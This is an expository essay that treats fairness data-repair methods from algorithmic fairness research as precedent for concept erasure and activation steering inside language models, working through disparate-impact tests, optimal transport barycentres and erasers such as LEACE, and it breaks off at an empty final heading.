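# Fairness data repair methods as precedent for editing model internals

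## What data repair is and how it compares with editing a model's internals

Data repair is a family of methods from research on algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions treat different groups of people. An organisation changes the recorded values in a data set so that groups such as men and women look alike, then builds its decision system from the changed data. More recently, researchers have applied closely related mathematics to the numbers that a neural network computes internally, to remove a concept such as gender or to stop a behaviour such as writing abusive text. Data repair already has a record of guarantees, failures and legal dispute. How much of that record applies to editing a network depends on how alike the two practices are.

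### Why deleting a column is not enough

Suppose a firm wants software to sort job applications. It has a table of past applicants with one row per person. One column records sex, others record test scores, schools and hobbies, and the last records whether the firm hired the person. A *classifier* is a rule that guesses the last column from the others. Fitting the rule to past rows is called training. Sex, written S, is the *protected attribute*, a trait on which the decision should not depend. The other columns that describe the person are *features*.

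Deleting the sex column does not prevent discrimination, because a model can still use *proxies*, other features that predict the protected attribute. Amazon had this problem with a hiring tool it began building in 2014, according to The Star's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", which appears in the names of women's organisations and colleges. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* reports that Amazon noticed this in 2015 and made the tool treat such terms as neutral. By early 2017 Amazon had abandoned the tool because it could not be sure the tool would not learn another way to discriminate.

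Weak proxies are harder to spot than a word like "women's", because each looks harmless by itself. *Classification*, a chapter of Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023), gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which were slightly correlated with being female in the United States. One visit is almost useless for guessing someone's sex, but a browsing history contains many clues of that strength. Suppose two groups are the same size and their averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of a set of independent features. The best possible guess of a person's group is right 54 per cent of the time using one feature, 84 per cent using 100 and 98 per cent using 400.

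Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, measured the same accumulation with language models. They generated 100 neutral résumés for real job listings in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with four ethnic groups and two genders, without changing any qualifications. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then guessed the applicant's gender. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.47 both without additions and with languages alone. Activities raised the score to 0.77, volunteering to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98. For ethnicity, it scored about 0.97 with languages alone. The researchers drew their additions from common stereotypes, so these scores probably overstate how much an ordinary résumé reveals. Still, *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found gender easy to recover from German résumés written by language models, even after anonymisation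 and a rewrite into gender-neutral wording. Those résumés revealed ethnicity only weakly.

None of this shows which group gains from a proxy. In Singapore, the résumés of Chinese men usually ranked highest. But *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of 14 models, found that the direction of racial bias changes between model generations. OpenAI's models favoured White applicants by about 2 percentage points in 2023 and Black applicants by a small margin in 2024, and the gap had disappeared by 2026.

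### Changing the data instead of the classifier

The firm can change the data before training, change how the classifier trains, or adjust the finished classifier's decisions, for instance by setting a different pass mark for each group. *Repair* means changing only the data.

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, leave the sex column and the past hiring outcomes unchanged and modify only the features. In an invented example, women's scores on an admissions test average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, while men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. After repair, both groups average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A woman who scored 750 and a man who scored 500, each two standard deviations above their group's average, both end up with 625. Everyone keeps their rank within their group, so a classifier can still prefer stronger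 applicants, but the score no longer provides any information about the applicant's sex.

Researchers still use the method as a point of comparison. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) tests it, under the name Disparate Impact Remover, alongside three other ways of processing data before training. Later versions draw on optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists them as a separate category.

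Data repair is attractive because one repair covers every later use. If the repaired features are statistically independent of sex, then so is anything a classifier computes from them alone. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that processing data cannot add information the data did not contain. The features must be independent of sex jointly, not just one at a time, because features that are weak proxies individually can together predict sex well.

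A classifier that meets this condition has *parity*, meaning that it accepts the same share of each group. Parity concerns only these rates. *Classification* points out that a firm could satisfy it while choosing carefully among the applicants of one group and carelessly among those of the other. The alternatives to repair have their own drawbacks. Changing the training can preserve more accuracy but requires access to the training process, and adjusting the decisions afterwards works on any finished classifier but uses group membership openly.

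### What there is to edit inside a language model

A language model works on text cut into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of *layers*, and at each layer the model holds a long list of numbers for every token. This list is the *activation*, or representation. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the two parts of a layer: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a small network that processes each position separately. Both add their output to the activation that is already there. If h is the activation entering a layer, then roughly

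h(next) = h + attention output + small network's output

An engineer who adds a vector to h therefore changes the input of every later layer too.

Researchers in this field use the word *concept* loosely. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) use it for any feature that people can understand, such as a behaviour, a piece of knowledge or a personality trait. For honesty, one of their examples, researchers run the model on inputs that tell it to be honest and on inputs that tell it to lie, then subtract one set of activations from the other to get a direction in activation space associated with honesty.

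A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a concept from a model's activations, and a linear probe does this using only a weighted sum. The overview in *UniSteer* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the concepts researchers have found with such probes and related methods. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

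*Concept erasure* changes a model's activations so that a probe can no longer recover the concept from them. The usual target is *linear guardedness*, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as the state in which no linear probe does better than a constant guess. Nonlinear probes may still recover the concept, and Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) try to prevent this in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*.

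*Steering* changes activations to resemble those associated with a desired behaviour. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) describes an edit that moves the activations of toxic text towards those of non-toxic text and leaves the non-toxic activations unchanged. Erasure would work badly here, because a model that cannot distinguish toxic from non-toxic text might produce toxic text more often.

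The hiring problem can also arise inside a language model. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), language models screened résumés that differed only in cues to race or gender. Written instructions against bias worked in simple tests but stopped working when the tests included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent, in favour of Black and female candidates. Colleges acted as proxies for race, as the models treated members of the alumni networks of Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, differently from members of Georgetown's or Emory's.

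For each layer the authors computed a direction u, of length 1, along which the average activations of the two groups differ, and the midpoint b between those averages. Their edit replaces every activation v with

v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. Each activation lands on the midpoint in that one direction and stays put in all directions at right angles to it. The gaps fell below 2.5 per cent, and typically below 1. The edit also shrank the gaps due to colleges, although the authors had derived it from a separate data set in which names signalled race. In spirit this is what Feldman and colleagues did to test scores, with one loss: their repair preserves each person's rank within the group, while the midpoint edit gives everyone the same value along u.

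### The argument from precedent

The correspondence looks like this, with S standing for the protected attribute on one side and for the unwanted concept on the other.

| Fairness repair | Editing activations |
|---|---|
| Group, such as women or men | Concept, present or absent, such as toxic or non-toxic text |
| Feature, such as a test score | Activation, or one direction in it |
| Classifier that someone trains later | Later layers of the same network |
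| Repaired data | Edited activations |

If the pairs match well enough, what people have learned about repair is evidence about editing activations. The argument needs four premises:

1. The operations are mathematically the same, or close.
2. The guarantees carry over.
3. The failures carry over.
4. The legal and moral questions carry over.

One can accept some of these and reject others. The mathematical connection has the best initial support. Simai and colleagues list Feldman and colleagues' repair among the earlier work on changing representations. One of the steering formulas that Singh and colleagues derive is also the optimal transport map between two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions.

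It is less certain that data repair's guarantees carry over to model editing, because a theorem applies only where its assumptions hold, even if the formula is the same. The guarantee that repair covers every later classifier requires full independence, which is a much stronger condition than linear guardedness. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) notes that a later model may still infer the concept indirectly from other information that the edit preserved.

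Failures of data repair carry over to model editing more easily, since the two only have to share the cause of the failure. One likely shared cause is correlation between S and the task. In He and colleagues' chest X-rays, the presence of a chest tube is correlated with the diagnosis, and after erasure it was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

The legal and moral questions depend on what S is. Feldman and colleagues built their method around disparate impact, the US legal term for a neutral practice with unequal results. The same questions clearly arise when S is race inside a hiring model, but the case for applying that law seems weak when S is toxicity, because there are no two groups of applicants with competing claims.

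Fairness repair usually aims for parity, so it can move both groups to a shared middle position. Someone who wants a model to stop writing abuse wants to move only the abusive side, because text halfway between abusive and civil is no use to them. Model editing can also aim for parity, however, as Karvonen and Marks did inside a language model.

The other difference is that a fairness classifier usually trains on the repaired data and adapts to it, whereas a network's later layers keep the weights they learned from unedited activations. Fixed weights help because the layers cannot adjust to exploit a leftover proxy, as a newly trained classifier can, but they are also a drawback because an edited activation may be unlike anything the layers processed in training. When Karvonen and Marks set the demographic directions to zero instead of to the midpoint, Google's Gemma-3 models stopped giving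 valid answers. Even the midpoint edit lowered the smaller Gemma-3 model's score by 3.7 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

How an edit affects later layers is often unclear. Steering usually changes a single layer, and *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* (2026) lists as a weakness that the method does not address how the remaining layers process the change. After an edit at one token, later layers can also still pick up the concept from other tokens through attention. Karvonen and Marks edited every token at every layer.

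Some cases of editing a model's internals also fully match the fairness setting. He et al. consider hospitals that share edited representations of medical images instead of the images. The recipients train their own classifiers on these representations, and an attacker can do the same to try to recover the attribute that the hospital tried to remove.

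## What it means for a group or concept to be undetectable

A repair works if nobody can guess the group from the repaired data. An attacker who trains a classifier to guess the group from a hospital's edited images is therefore also testing the edit. A precise definition must state how accurate a guess has to be to count as detection, and which classifiers are allowed. Data repair methods aim to prevent detection by any possible classifier, while most work on concept erasure aims only to prevent detection by linear ones.

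### Unequal acceptance rates give the group away

Under the *80 per cent rule*, a selection process has disparate impact if the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate is 80 per cent or less of the favoured group's. Feldman and colleagues take the rule from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and use it as their working definition. They add that the Supreme Court has resisted a "rigid mathematical formula" and that an employer can defend a disparity as a business necessity.

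Suppose a firm accepts 40 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men. The ratio of the two rates is 0.8, exactly at the limit. Someone who sees only the firm's decisions has to guess each applicant's sex. The obvious strategy is to guess "man" for everyone the firm accepted and "woman" for everyone it rejected. This is wrong for the 40 per cent of women who were accepted and the 50 per cent of men who were rejected. The average of these two error rates, 0.45, is the *balanced error rate*. Tossing a coin would give 0.5. Because both groups count equally whatever their size, always guessing the larger group does not give a low balanced error rate.

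In symbols, let a be the acceptance rate of the disadvantaged group and b that of the favoured group. Then

balanced error rate = (a + (1 − b)) / 2 = 1/2 − (b − a)/2

The rule finds disparate impact when b is at least 1.25a, which means that the gap b − a is at least a/4. Putting this into the formula gives

balanced error rate ≤ 1/2 − a/8

Feldman and colleagues write β instead of a, so their threshold is 1/2 − β/8. When β = 0.4, the threshold is 0.45, as in the example.

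A decision with disparate impact is therefore itself a predictor of the group. Their theorem also establishes the converse. If someone can predict the group this well from the features, an employer could accept exactly the people predicted to belong to the favoured group, and disparate impact would follow. The theorem is about whether the data make disparate impact possible, whether or not any employer causes it.

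### Certifying a data set

Feldman and colleagues turn the theorem into a test that an auditor can run without seeing the employer's software. The auditor trains a classifier to predict the group from the features, minimizing the balanced error rate, then estimates β from the data and calculates the threshold. If the classifier's error is above the threshold, the auditor certifies the data as free of disparate impact. In their experiments, the three classifiers they trained on certified data showed no disparate impact.

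The proof behind the certificate assumes that the auditor's classifier reaches the lowest possible error. A weaker classifier makes more mistakes, which makes the data look safer than they are.

The certificate also depends on β, the share of women who pass. Suppose a firm selects on a weak proxy for sex, a normally distributed score on which men average a fifth of a standard deviation more than women. The best possible guess of sex from this score has a balanced error rate of 0.46. If the firm sets the pass mark so that 40 per cent of women pass, 48 per cent of men pass, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.84. If it raises the mark until only 4 per cent of women pass, 6 per cent of men pass, and the ratio drops to 0.66. The firm now breaks the 80 per cent rule, even though the score predicts sex no better than before.

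The test handles both cases if the auditor uses the right β. The threshold is 0.45 in the first case and 0.495 in the second, so an error of 0.46 passes only in the first. But a certificate issued at β = 0.4 does not cover a firm that later becomes more selective. As β approaches zero, the threshold approaches 1/2, and almost no real data set could pass.

Feldman and colleagues suggest that a firm could exploit this weakness by interviewing many applicants from the protected group and hiring few of them, which lowers β. The trick looks less useful than they imply because it would also worsen the firm's acceptance ratio, which anyone with the hiring figures can compute directly.

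### Only identical distributions defeat every classifier

The auditor's problem would disappear if there were a formula for the best possible guess. del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, provide one:

lowest balanced error rate = (1 − total variation distance) / 2

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. By the earlier formula, the balanced error rate is 1/2 − (b − a)/2. A classifier chooses which feature values to accept, and b − a is the difference in the probability that the two groups' distributions assign to those values. The best classifier maximizes this difference, and the maximum is the total variation distance by definition, so the lowest possible balanced error rate is 1/2 minus half the total variation distance.

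For two groups of equal size, the best possible accuracy is therefore (1 + total variation distance)/2. The earlier accuracies of 54, 84 and 98 per cent for 1, 100 and 400 weak proxies correspond to distances of 0.08, 0.68 and 0.95.

The distance also limits how unequal any decision can be. From the bound that del Barrio and colleagues derive, the ratio of acceptance rates is at least

1 / (1 + total variation distance / a)

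With a distance of 0.08, the ratio cannot fall below 0.83 if the firm accepts 40 per cent of the disadvantaged group. If the firm accepts only 4 per cent, this lower bound drops to 0.33. This is the problem with small β again. Only a distance of zero removes it for every acceptance rate, because the groups' distributions are then identical and every classifier has parity.

Del Barrio and colleagues find the total variation distance hard to compute in practice. Like earlier authors, they build their repair on the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. A trained classifier can only give a lower bound on the total variation distance. For example, a balanced error rate of 0.3 on new cases implies a distance of at least about 0.4. A classifier's failure doesn't show that the distance is small, because a better classifier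 might still succeed.

### Linear guardedness and LEACE

Linear guardedness is much easier to achieve. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that it holds exactly when every group has the same mean activation, however else the distributions differ.

A linear probe gives each activation x a score, w·x + c, where w is a list of weights and c is a constant. Training picks w and c to minimise a loss, a penalty for wrong scores. The theorem covers convex losses, whose curve never bends downwards, including the usual losses of logistic regression and least squares. For any convex loss, a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average score (Jensen's inequality). Because the score is linear, a group's average score is the score of its average activation. If the groups have the same average activation, they have the same average score, and a probe that gave every activation that score would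 do at least as well. If the average activations differ, a logistic probe can do better than a constant score by putting a little weight on the direction in which they differ.

The authors' eraser, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), equalises the means while moving the activations as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. It works on one activation at a time:

1. Subtract the overall mean.
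2. *Whiten* the result, which means rescaling the space so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions correlate.
3. Keep only the part that lies along directions correlated with S. With two groups there is one such direction.
4. Undo the whitening.
5. Subtract what is left from the original activation.

For two groups this comes to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ]

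where μ is the overall mean, δ is the difference between the group means, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which must have an inverse for this form to work. If x is either group's mean, r(x) is μ.

One can also equalise the means without whitening, by flattening the activations along the line between the means. Karvonen and Marks' midpoint edit for hiring models has this form. But flattening can remove more than it needs to. In an example from Belrose and colleagues, an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 or −1 at random. The second is the first plus S, where S is also 1 or −1 and is independent of the first. Setting the second number to zero removes S, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces the second number with a copy of the first, which removes only S, with an average squared change of 1.

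Belrose and colleagues tried LEACE on short biographies labelled with gender and profession, using activations from BERT, an older Google language model. After erasure, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance, while the accuracy of an existing profession classifier fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. The gap between genders in how often the classifier recognised a person's profession shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased activations, the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement.

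To erase a concept throughout a network, "LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" fits erasers one layer at a time. It edits the first layer's activations, runs the edited activations through to the second layer, fits a new eraser there, and continues. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited network could leave some of the concept behind, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive.

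### What equal means leave behind

An activation could be a single number, normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups but with variance 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The means are equal, so linear guardedness holds and LEACE would change nothing. Logistic regression can do no better than ignore the number.

A probe that squares the number does better, because values far from zero come mostly from the second group. The two bell curves cross at about −1.36 and 1.36. Guessing the first group between those points and the second group outside them gives a balanced error rate of 0.34. No classifier can do better, because the total variation distance between the two curves is 0.32.

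Even a simple cut-off can reveal information about the group. Suppose a firm accepts everyone whose number is above 1.36. It accepts 25 per cent of the second group and 9 per cent of the first, a ratio of 0.35, far below the 0.8 that the rule requires. As a guess about the group, this decision has a balanced error rate of 0.42. The theorem does not rule this out, because it covers scores and the losses computed from them, and turning a score into a yes or no is not linear. Belrose and colleagues also prove that linear guardedness gives every linear predictor "statistical parity", but they mean equal average scores, which do not guarantee equal acceptance rates. So linear guardedness does not guarantee that a firm meets the 80 per cent rule, even if the firm ranks applicants by one weighted sum of their features.

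Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, had already asked what a later classifier's decisions could reveal about S. They prove that if the classifier has two possible outputs, its decisions reveal no more about S than the guarded activations do. But their proof uses a stricter kind of guardedness, against probes that themselves make a hard two-way choice, and the pair of bell curves is not guarded in this stricter sense.

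With more than two outputs, the protection can fail completely. For example, activations might form four clusters, one in each quarter of a plane, with the concept present in two diagonally opposite clusters. If the clusters are equally large and equally far from the centre, the activations with the concept and those without it both have their mean at the centre. A linear classifier with four classes can still identify the quarter, which determines whether the concept is present. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the same failure can occur in more general arrangements of this type.

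Earlier researchers argued that a language model's output layer could not recover a linearly erased concept, because that layer is linear. According to Ravfogel and colleagues, this argument fails because the softmax step, which turns the layer's scores into probabilities, is nonlinear. An output layer chooses among thousands of tokens, so it has far more classes than the example needs. The same mechanism may have helped the retrained profession classifier, which had 28 classes, become biased again. Another possible cause is gender information that remains among people in the same profession.

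### Reading an erased concept again

Doubts about erasure began with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg argued that the methods then used to remove gender bias from embeddings only hid it.

LEACE has a proof that those methods lacked, but a nonlinear probe can recover the attributes it erases too. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) trained small neural networks to recover attributes before and after applying LEACE. In the tweet data, "race" means a label for African-American or Standard American English, and in the word embeddings, "gender" means a word's association with men or women.

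| Attribute | Probe accuracy before | After LEACE | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in word embeddings | 100% | 96.3% | 50% |
| Gender in biographies | 99.4% | 98.6% | 53.5% |
| Race in tweets | 88.0% | 84.5% | 50% |

In the biographies, LEACE removes one of 768 dimensions, and a small network can evidently still predict gender from the rest. By these figures, LEACE fails almost completely for anyone who plans to publish edited activations.

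They are weaker evidence about an edit inside a working model, whose later layers are not retrained. Belrose and colleagues defend linear erasure on related grounds, arguing that nonlinear methods may be unnecessary because interpretability research suggests that networks encode many features in linear subspaces. Whether they do is an empirical question that their theorem does not settle. Linear measures remain in use. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* scores a concept by how much a linear or logistic probe outperforms the best constant guess, and uses LEACE as its eraser.

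### Erasers built to stop nonlinear probes

One early approach trained a representation against an adversary, a second network that tries to recover the concept. Even when that adversary failed, newly trained ones could often recover the concept. Another approach mapped activations into a richer space of nonlinear features and erased the concept linearly there. According to *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026), this protects only against probes that are linear in that space.

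Newer erasure methods are designed to make the groups' distributions identical, which is the condition in del Barrio and colleagues' theorem. Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, learns a projection that discards some dimensions of the activations and keeps the rest. Training minimises the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of cases within each group with their similarity across groups. With the type of similarity function they use, this measure is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Training is not guaranteed to bring it to zero, and a low value on a sample does not guarantee a low value for the whole population. LEOPARD works better after a first pass with LEACE, because on its own it tends to leave strong linear traces.

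Stronger erasure also removes more of the other information. When Saillenfest and Lemberger kept 150 of the 768 dimensions in the biographies, their probe recovered gender 55.9 per cent of the time, against 53.5 per cent by chance. Profession accuracy fell from 80.0 to 65.5 per cent. With 50 dimensions, probe accuracy and profession accuracy both fell to 54.1 per cent.

Akbari and colleagues' Obliviator instead passes the activations through a series of small trained networks. It minimises the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which measures how strongly smooth functions of the activation vary with functions of S. For suitable choices of function family, the criterion is zero exactly when the activation and S are independent. As with LEOPARD, the guarantee applies if the true value reaches zero, but training only lowers an estimate from a sample. Obliviator brought nonlinear probes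 down to about chance, where the best earlier eraser left them 8 to 14 percentage points above it, depending on the data set and on whether Akbari and colleagues had first fine-tuned BERT for the task.

Simai and colleagues offer the most complete theory. Their encoder turns an activation into an erased version, and a decoder rebuilds the original from the erased version and the value of S. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises dependence between the erased version and S. Since the decoder receives S separately, the erased version doesn't need to contain it. They prove that if rebuilding is perfect and the erased version is independent of S, no probe can recover S from it and nothing else is lost.

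The first half of that conclusion adds little, because independence is already one of the premises. The second half, that erasure need not destroy anything else, is the substantive claim. It relies on a strong assumption, that the activation combines S with other information that is itself independent of S. The authors call this assumption idealised and acknowledge that training may not reach the conditions of the theorem. Even so, with gender accuracy near chance at about 56 per cent on the BERT biographies, their method kept profession accuracy at about 74 per cent, compared with about 56 per cent for Obliviator, or 61 when Obliviator could use the profession labels during erasure.

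Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can stop every nonlinear probe without damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an activation could contain S in encrypted form, and removing S would be as hard as breaking the encryption. The results from 2025 and 2026 do not refute the conjecture, because they come from a few standard data sets that show no sign of encryption, and the evidence for erasure is that particular probes failed to detect S.

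The choice of probe seems to matter a good deal. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's tests on the biographies, an older eraser called KRaM left gender accuracy only 3 points above chance. When Akbari and colleagues compared KRaM with other older erasers on BERT biographies, even the best of them left accuracy 8 points above chance. Akbari and colleagues report the highest accuracy among several nonlinear probes, which probably explains part of the difference, though they may also have configured the erasers differently.

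Probe accuracy only a few points above chance can matter legally. Suppose a probe is equally accurate on both groups and an employer uses its predictions as hiring decisions. At 55.6 per cent accuracy, the employer would accept 55.6 per cent of one group and 44.4 per cent of the other, a ratio of 0.8. On the tweets, where chance is 50 per cent, Saillenfest and Lemberger's probe still reached 57.2 per cent accuracy after the strongest version of their two-stage erasure.

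## Moving every group to one shared distribution

LEOPARD and Obliviator need training to bring the groups' distributions close together. For a single numerical feature, a short formula makes the distributions identical without training. *Full repair* moves every group to one shared distribution, while partial repair moves them only part of the way.

### Repairing one feature

The method of Feldman and colleagues replaces each value in two steps:

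1. Find the value's rank within its own group, meaning the share of the group with that value or a lower one.
2. Replace the value with the one that has the same rank in the shared distribution.

The repaired value is Q(F(x)), where F gives the rank of x within its group and Q gives the value at each rank of the shared distribution. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every group, so applying the same Q to all of them gives every group the same distribution.

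With two groups, the shared value at each rank lies halfway between the groups' values. In the admissions example, women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men 400 with a standard deviation of 50. If the scores are normally distributed, the woman with 750 and the man with 500 are both at about the 97.7th percentile of their group, although Feldman and colleagues write 95th. Both receive the halfway value, 625. Across all ranks, the procedure reduces to

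repaired score = 475 + 75 × (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Equal scores can therefore end up far apart. A woman who scored 500 is half a standard deviation below the women's mean, so she receives 437.5, while the man with the same score receives 625.

Groups in real data usually differ in size, so Feldman and colleagues sort each group into as many buckets as the smallest group has members and represent each bucket by its median. A small group therefore makes the repair coarse for every group.

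Johndrow and Lum (2017) point out in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* that yes-or-no features cause a worse problem. Everyone with a "yes" moves to one new value and everyone with a "no" to another, so the feature reveals as much about the group as before. Johndrow and Lum solve this by drawing ranks at random. Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men, and 30 per cent of the women and 50 per cent of the men hold a certificate. Each woman without one gets a random rank between 0 and 0.7, and each man with one gets a random rank between 0.5 and 1. Across both groups 40 per cent hold the certificate, so every rank above 0.6 becomes a "yes". One in seven women without a certificate therefore gains one, and one in five men with a certificate loses it. Both groups are now at 40 per cent, but some individual records are wrong.

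### Wasserstein distance, transport maps and barycentres

There are many ways to make two distributions match, and optimal transport picks the cheapest. Suppose that moving a score by d points costs d². The squared *Wasserstein distance* between distributions P and P′ is the lowest possible average cost of turning one into the other:

W(P, P′)² = minimum of the average of (X − Y)²

The minimum is taken over all ways of pairing values X from P with values Y from P′. An *optimal transport map* is a rule that achieves this minimum by moving each X to a Y.

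For a single feature, the map that minimizes the total squared change in scores keeps everyone in order, so it matches equal ranks, as the repair does. For example, if scores of 0 and 1 move to 2 and 3, the total is 4 + 4 = 8 if the order stays the same and 9 + 1 = 10 if the two cross. In the admissions example, a woman who is z standard deviations above the women's mean has 150 + 50z more points than the man of the same rank. The average square of this gap is 150² + 50² = 25,000, so the distance is about 158 points.

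The *barycentre* is the distribution B that minimises

π₀ W(P₀, B)² + π₁ W(P₁, B)²

where π₀ and π₁ are weights that add up to 1, usually the groups' shares of the population. For a single feature, its value at each rank is the weighted mean of the groups' values at that rank. Equal weights give the distribution with mean 475 and standard deviation 75. If 70 per cent of applicants were men, the mean would be 445 and the standard deviation 65, and the two top scorers would receive 575. The larger group then moves less.

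Feldman and colleagues use a slightly different target, the median of the groups' values at each rank, which minimises the total distance the values move rather than the total squared distance. With two groups, any value between the two is a median, so choosing the midpoint is only a convention. With three groups, the median and mean can differ: values of 400, 500 and 750 have a median of 500 but a mean of 550.

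### How much accuracy the barycentre preserves

Del Barrio and colleagues justify the barycentre with a bound on lost accuracy. They compare the lowest error rate any classifier can reach on the repaired features with the lowest it can reach on the original features together with S. The difference is at most

2√2 × K × √(π₀ W(P₀, R)² + π₁ W(P₁, R)²)

where R is the shared distribution. The barycentre makes this bound as small as possible, by definition. K comes from a *Lipschitz assumption*, which limits how fast the probability of the outcome can change as the features change. If one more point on the test never raises an applicant's chance of success by more than 0.1 percentage points, then K is 0.001. A strict pass mark breaks the assumption altogether, because the chance jumps from 0 to 1.

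In the admissions example with equal groups, the square root is about 79 points and the bound is about 224K. The extra error cannot exceed 0.5 anyway, because a classifier never has to be wrong more than half the time. The bound is therefore uninformative when K is above 0.0022, meaning that the chance of success somewhere rises faster than 22 percentage points per 100 points of score. Many useful tests probably exceed that rate.

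The theorem as stated needs another condition. Suppose women and men already have the same distribution of scores, and a firm hired every man and no woman. Repair changes no scores, so the bound is zero. But a classifier with access to S reproduces the firm's decisions perfectly, while one that has only the scores is wrong half the time if the groups are equally large. The proof applies the best original rule to the repaired scores, which doesn't work without S if that rule sets a different standard for each group. The bound therefore accounts for the error added by moving the features, but not for the error added by no longer using S. It does hold if the classifier receives S along with the repaired features, or if the outcome depends on the features in the same way in both groups.

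Even where the bound holds, it is only an upper bound on the loss, as del Barrio and colleagues acknowledge. The barycentre has the smallest bound, but another shared distribution could have a smaller loss. For a single feature, the choice of shared distribution often makes no difference. Johndrow and Lum note that random forests and similar methods use only the order of the values, so the choice doesn't affect them as long as it keeps everyone's order. It doesn't affect the best possible classifier either. For example, a score with mean 475 and standard deviation 75 contains as much information as the same score rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

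The case for the barycentre is stronger when the classifier cannot adapt. Johndrow and Lum minimise the distance because a linear model's predictions change little if the features move little. A classifier already trained on the original data is even less flexible, and so are the later layers of a neural network, which were trained on unedited activations.

### When the prediction is a number

*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) applies to regression, which predicts a number such as a salary. It leaves the features alone and adjusts the predictions so that they have the same distribution in every group. The paper gives an exact method for doing this with the least squared error: take the best unrestricted predictions and move each group's distribution of predictions to the barycentre of those distributions, weighted by group size. The extra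 squared error equals the weighted sum of squared Wasserstein distances from the groups' distributions to the barycentre, which is the sum the barycentre minimises.

This is an equality and requires no Lipschitz assumption, only that each group's predictions have a density, so that no block of people shares a single predicted value. It holds because transport and the loss of accuracy are both measured here by the average squared change in the prediction.

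Chzhen and colleagues use pay as their example. Suppose a minority makes up 30 per cent of candidates, and at some rank the market pays its members $40,000 and majority candidates $50,000. The fair prediction for both is 0.3 × 40,000 + 0.7 × 50,000 = $47,000. Chzhen and colleagues calculate that employing one person from each group at the same rank now costs more, in this case $94,000 instead of $90,000. But an employer's total wage bill need not rise. For example, three minority and seven majority employees at this rank cost $470,000 both before and after.

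The table shows their results with random forests, averaged over 30 random splits of each data set. The gap is the largest difference, across all cut-offs, between the groups' shares of predictions below the cut-off.

| Prediction | Protected attribute | Gap before | Gap after | Rise in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime in US communities | Race | 0.45 | 0.08 | 65% |
| Grades of US law students | Race | 0.11 | 0.02 | 39% |
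| Grades in a US youth survey | Race | 0.55 | 0.03 | 27% |
| Grades in Portuguese schools | Gender | 0.45 | 0.02 | 16% |
| First-semester university grades | Gender | 0.10 | 0.01 | 14% |

The error for the law students rose by 39 per cent, even though their predictions were already similar across groups and the theorem therefore suggests only a small increase. Errors in estimating the groups' distributions may explain part of this. The way Chzhen and colleagues chose each model's settings may also have contributed, because they accepted up to 10 per cent more error to get a smaller gap.

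Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020) independently proved the same result in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*. They also explain that the best prediction under squared error is a probability such as 0.7, whereas a classifier has to answer yes or no. The result therefore applies to a classifier's scores before anyone sets a cut-off, but it does not give the exact increase in wrong decisions.

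*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) extends the approach to counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction be the same if they had belonged to another group. Its solution uses a separate barycentre for each value of an additional variable.

Adjusting predictions is easier than repairing features, since a prediction is a single number. But it covers only that one prediction.

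### Several features at once

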